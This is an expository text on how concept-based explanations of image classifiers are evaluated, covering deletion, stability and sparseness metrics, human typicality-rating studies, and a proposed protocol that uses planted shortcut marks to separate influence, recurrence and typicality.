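A zebra's legs can be typical of zebras and still have almost no effect on a classifier, so measuring a concept's influence on the classifier cannot show whether a method has correctly labelled it prototypical or peripheral. Researchers usually evaluate concept-based explanations on deletion, stability, consistency and sparseness. None of these tests uses people's judgements of typicality, so evidence about those judgements has to come from other studies.

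### Deletion

In a deletion test, the analyst ranks the concepts, removes the top $m$ from each of $n$ pictures, and calculates the average fall in the class score:

$$D(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f(x_j) - f(x_j \setminus \{c_1,\dots,c_m\})\right]$$

If the fall is much larger than after removing $m$ random concepts, the ranking has found concepts that the network depends on. This test is a useful check on methods such as PCX, which only estimate influence by calculating relevance, without removing anything. The test cannot validate a claim of typicality, because it measures only influence.

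Suppose, for example, that one method labels the beak, the water and the photographer's mark in the mallard photograph as prototypical, while another labels the beak, the water and the wing. The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes that the effects are additive.

| Concepts labelled prototypical | Fall in score when all three are masked | Lowest recurrence among the three |
|---|---|---|
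| Beak, water, mark | 2.4 + 2.6 + 2.2 = 7.2 | 5% (mark) |
| Beak, water, wing | 2.4 + 2.6 + 0.4 = 5.4 | 70% (water) |

The split that includes the mark does better on the deletion test, although the mark appears in only one in 20 mallard pictures. If we used deletion to choose between the methods, we would choose the method that fails on recurrence.

Some influence scores also depend on how often a concept is present. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, correct for this when they measure which visual properties matter to a ProtoPNet prototype. They change a picture's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture and record how far its similarity to the prototype falls. If $g_k$ is the original similarity of picture $k$ and $\hat{g}_k$ is the similarity after the change, the importance of the property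 is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k (g_k - \hat{g}_k)\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Suppose a prototype for an orange beak has a similarity of 4 to two pictures and 0.1 to eight others, which show no such beak. Changing the hue lowers the similarity by 2 in the two pictures with the beak and has no effect on the rest. The plain average of these drops is 0.4, which makes hue look unimportant, while the average weighted by the original similarities is 16 / 8.8 ≈ 1.8. The weighted score describes influence where the prototype is present, so the analyst still has to report separately how often the prototype recurs.

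### Stability, consistency and sparseness

To measure stability, the analyst extracts concepts from two random subsets of the data, matches each concept $\mathbf{c}_k$ with its closest counterpart $\mathbf{c}'_k$, and averages the similarities:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\mathbf{c}_k, \mathbf{c}'_k)$$

A concept that comes from a handful of odd pictures will probably not appear in both subsets, so stability gives some evidence that a concept recurs. However, a stable concept need not be common. If the photographer's mark is on 50 of 1,000 mallard pictures, each half will contain about 25 marked pictures, which may be enough for a method to find the mark both times. Testing whether interactions transfer between networks has a similar weakness.

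Consistency within a class is a more direct test of recurrence. If $a_k(x)$ is the strongest response to concept $k$ in picture $x$, the simplest measure is the share of the class's pictures $X_c$ in which the response exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$R_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : a_k(x) > t\}|}{|X_c|}$$

The split depends on the threshold and assumes that a concept always responds to the same kind of thing, which may not be true. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023) found a ProtoPNet prototype that showed the neck of a rusty blackbird but matched the eyes, beak or neck in other pictures. When they cropped a picture of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. A person therefore has to check where a concept responds before counting it as one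 recurring part.

Sparseness measures how much of an explanation a few concepts carry. A common formula for a list $\mathbf{v}$ of $n$ values is

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 / \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares. Four equal values have a sparseness of 0, the values 5, 1, 1 and 1 have about 0.49, and a single value among three zeros has 1. A sparse explanation is easier to read, but a network that used only the photographer's mark would get the highest possible score.

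The PCMNet and PCX papers both report deletion, stability and sparseness scores. These scores are evidence about faithfulness, reliability and readability, but they don't measure whether people would agree with the split.

### Human ratings of whole pictures

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, made an early comparison between classifiers and people. They found 16 new pictures for each of eight ImageNet categories, including bananas, envelopes, pillows and teapots. Thirty people rated from 1 to 7 how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. The researchers compared the average ratings with the probabilities that three convolutional networks gave to the correct class.

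The rank correlation, averaged over the categories, was 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. Combining the three networks raised it to 0.71. An older type of classifier with hand-designed features reached only 0.28, so a large training set alone is not enough to produce the result. The ratings of two random halves of the group correlated at 0.92, roughly the highest value a network could be expected to reach.

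The average correlation hides large differences between categories. For teapots, the three correlations were between 0.07 and 0.38. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as these. Lake and colleagues suggest that people may compare bananas with an ideal rather than with the average banana they have seen. People rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative ones, but OverFeat did the opposite, perhaps because ImageNet's training pictures include few bed pillows. OverFeat's pillow ratings may therefore reflect the data set better than the category.

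In Lake and colleagues' experiment, the class score and similarity to the class average predicted typicality ratings about equally well. For OverFeat and AlexNet, the raw class score correlated with the ratings at 0.65 and 0.67, and similarity to the class average in the top layer correlated with them at 0.67 on average. These results do not support the claim, made for the Computational Prototype Model, that distance from a class centre is a better sign of typicality than the class score.

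Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, later used many more categories, with typicality judgements for 1,500 labels with five pictures each. The 902 participants saw a label with its pictures and chose the most and the least typical, which gave 30 judgements per picture. For each of 26 networks, the researchers averaged the activations for 100 to 200 pictures of each label and measured how close each rated picture was to that average. The highest rank correlation with the human scores was only 0.400, from a layer of DarkNet-53.

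Lake and colleagues' 0.67 came from an easier test, so the difference does not mean that networks got worse. Lake and colleagues chose pictures that varied as much as possible, which makes typicality easier to predict. Günther and colleagues' participants compared pictures only within a label, so a correlation across all the labels is a harder test.

More accurate classifiers did not match people better. Across five sets of human data, including similarity judgements and reaction times, the layer that matched people best overall came from GoogLeNet, a 2015 network that classified 66.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Several other networks exceeded 75%. Günther and colleagues speculate that training networks to make fine distinctions, such as between two species of salamander, gives too much weight to details and too little to overall shape. This would also explain why influential features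 need not be typical.

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, returned to the same judgements with newer networks. They kept 785 labels whose five pictures all clearly belonged to the category. They used five vision transformers, including CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and combined each with three ways of scoring a picture:

- by its closeness to the category's average (the prototype model)
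- by its closeness to many stored examples (the exemplar model)
- by the class score of a linear classifier

Each of the 15 combinations was used to predict which of five pictures a person would choose as most typical and which as least typical. There are 20 possible answers, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The prototype model with the ImageNet classifier did best, at 15.3%, but it was not significantly better than all the others. Because people disagree with each other, predictions based on the other participants would be right only about 32.75% of the time. The best combination therefore achieved a little over a third of the improvement over guessing that this limit allows. The linear classifier was clearly the most accurate at naming the category, but not necessarily the closest to people's judgements of typicality.

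In Inbar and Golan's results, CLIP's features are not clearly closer to human categories than those of other models, even though CLIP also learns from text. Language does seem to carry relevant information, though. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared eight language models and ten vision models on 27 categories and found that the language models were closer to human judgements. However, these judgements were about which members of a category are typical, such as robins among birds, and people may base them partly on knowledge that no photograph shows.

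Using only words, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested whether language models assign a higher probability to a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y" when X is the example that people name most readily. The models did better when people more strongly preferred one example over the other. *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, a project by Durovic, Mur and colleagues listed for the 2026 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, extends the question to human actions and measures reaction times.

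These judgements all apply to whole pictures or to members of a category, so they suit the Computational Prototype Model, which ranks pictures, better than PCMNet, which sorts features. If people rate a mallard photograph as highly typical, we cannot tell from the rating whether they noticed the beak, the plumage or the pond. A typical photograph can also contain an atypical feature, such as the photographer's mark. Rosch and Mervis's lists of attributes are closer to what we need, because they consist of features that people named.

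### Typical examples without human raters

Some measures of how typical a picture is do not need human raters. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five of them. They deliberately left "well represented" without a general definition and let each measure supply its own:

- Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network label $x + \delta$ differently from $x$. A well-represented picture needs a large change.
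- Holdout retraining starts with a trained network $f_\theta$ and continues its training on separate data, which gives $f_{\bar\theta}$. For a well-represented picture, the difference $\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\bar\theta}(x) \rVert$ is small.
- Ensemble agreement compares the outputs of $N$ networks of different sizes. It averages the divergence between every pair, $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\text{JS}(f_{\theta_i}(x), f_{\theta_j}(x))$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ.
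- Confidence is the average of the highest probability that each network gives to any class, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max f_{\theta_i}(x)$.
- Private training uses differential privacy, which adds noise and limits how much a network can learn from any single picture. A well-represented picture is one that the networks still classify correctly under strict privacy.

Carlini and colleagues report that the five measures correlate strongly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, which is unsurprising because they use similar groups of networks. Adversarial distance and holdout retraining also correlated strongly on the three smaller data sets. On ImageNet, adversarial distance was closer to ensemble agreement and confidence than to holdout retraining.

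Disagreements between the measures are more useful for our purpose, because a single score might not distinguish an error from an uncommon variety of the class. Some pictures had high confidence and agreement but did badly on the other measures. Among the "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST, these included a shirt that looked like a dress and others that looked like shorts. Carlini and colleagues call such cases memorised exceptions. Other pictures did badly only under private training, such as handwritten 1s with serifs, which are a rare but valid way to write the digit.

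They also tested the measures on 400 people, who assessed over 100,000 images in total. Each person saw grids of nine random pictures from one class and chose either the best or the worst example in each grid. People's choices correlated with all five measures. For instance, 25% of people asked for the worst MNIST digit chose one from the bottom tenth by adversarial distance, compared with 10% expected by chance. In a smaller test, 50 people saw identical grids. Agreement was 80% on the worst picture but only 27% on the best, where random choice would give 11%. People therefore seem to recognise poor examples much more consistently than ideal ones.

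*Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2022) proposes another score for pictures, based on how much the network's gradients vary. Pictures with low scores had less cluttered backgrounds and showed the object from more usual angles.

These measures do not transfer directly to concepts. If each concept got the average score of the pictures that contain it, a photographer's mark that appeared on 50 otherwise ordinary mallard pictures would get a high score too.

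Applying the procedures to the concepts themselves would be better, although most of them would then measure something else. The smallest change to a concept that alters the label measures the concept's influence, and agreement between networks on a concept is a form of transfer. Private training is the most promising procedure for measuring recurrence, because it makes signals from rare pictures harder to learn. If a network trained with strict privacy still uses a concept, the concept probably appears in many pictures. It could still be a shortcut, since the network could also learn a watermark that appears on every picture of a class.

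### What people see in a learned prototype

Typicality ratings for a concept are useful only if people understand the concept. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues tested people's understanding of prototypes with 15 participants and ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, such as snowmobiles and toasters. Participants saw only the prototypes and chose the correct class 98% of the time with those from ProtoPNet and 55% with those from ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and shares them between classes.

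The same people also judged each prototype separately. They unanimously found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's useful for identifying the class. Three of ProtoPNet's prototypes for snowmobiles, for example, showed background. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, so a few clear ones are enough for a correct guess. A correct guess is therefore poor evidence that every prototype is typical of the class.

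People do much worse when the classes are similar. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed people explanations for the two most probable bird species in each of ten pictures and asked which species the network had predicted. People were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's explanations, which is not significantly better than guessing. Their own method, ProtoConcepts, illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. People who saw its explanations were right 62.1% of the time, which is a significant improvement but still far from reliable.

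Seeing several patches can keep a person from misreading a concept. For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, a single ProtoPNet patch suggested that the prototype represented a red throat. The set of patches from ProtoConcepts showed a grey head and its transition to the body, with either red or grey on the throat. Someone who saw only the single patch might rate a red throat as highly typical of the males, although the network's concept was broader. Nauta and colleagues describe a similar case, where people would probably look for something green but the network matched the patches by texture, contrast and shape.

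Artificial pictures avoid some of this uncertainty because their designer knows which concepts they contain. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues created three classes of scenes from shapes such as cubes, cones and spheres, with some shapes shared between classes. In one class, all of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed the background, yet the network classified the test pictures accurately. When each class had two shapes of its own, the two prototypes for each class were similar, because one shape was enough to identify the class. The shape missing from the prototypes was designed to be just as typical of the class, so this is clear evidence that a network can classify accurately without learning every typical concept.

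### Measuring influence, recurrence and typicality together

A better check would measure the three properties separately on the same concepts. The protocol below combines procedures from these studies with known shortcuts.

1. Choose ten familiar ImageNet classes, including drakes and teapots, with about 900 training pictures and 400 test pictures each. Add a small blue triangle to 5% of the drake pictures and a small orange square to every teapot picture, in both sets. Keep a copy of each original, and use neither mark in any other class.
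2. Train a classifier, then add each mark to clean test pictures from the other eight classes. If the triangle does not raise the drake score or the square does not raise the teapot score, the network has not learned that shortcut. Make the mark larger or more frequent and train again.
3. Apply the method under test and record which concepts it labels prototypical before taking any other measurements. If it misses a planted mark altogether, record this as a failure to find a concept that the network uses.
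4. Measure influence by removing each concept from the test pictures that contain it and averaging the fall in the class score. For the planted marks, the original picture gives the exact effect of removal. The analyst can compare this with the effect of masking the mark with grey or a blur, and so find out how much error each baseline introduces.
5. Measure recurrence by asking two people, who cannot see the network's activations, to record which test pictures contain each concept. Counts from the other classes also give its cue validity.
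6. Measure typicality with at least 30 raters per concept. Show them the class name and several pictures with the concept outlined, ask them to describe the concept, and then ask how characteristic it is of the animal or object, from 1 to 7. The question should not refer to photographs, or water might get a high rating because it is common in pictures of drakes. Raters should also choose the least characteristic concept from small sets, since people agree more easily on poor examples. Compare two random halves of the raters to find out how reliable the ratings are.

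The marks have a known recurrence, and people have no reason to consider either one characteristic of its class. The table shows the results expected if the network learns both marks, and a plausible pattern for two parts of a drake.

| Concept | Influence | Recurrence in its class | Human typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle on drakes | High | 5% | Low |
| Square on teapots | High | 100% | Low |
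| Drake's head | High | High | High |
| Drake's wing | Low | High | High |

A method that sorts concepts by influence would label both marks, the triangle and the square, prototypical and the wing peripheral. A method that sorts by recurrence should label the square prototypical but not the triangle. If developers claim that their method finds what people consider typical, it should label the wing prototypical but neither of the marks.

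The analyst should compare the method's labels with each column separately. A combined score could rank the square and the wing equally, because each has two high values and one low one, even though only the wing belongs to its category.
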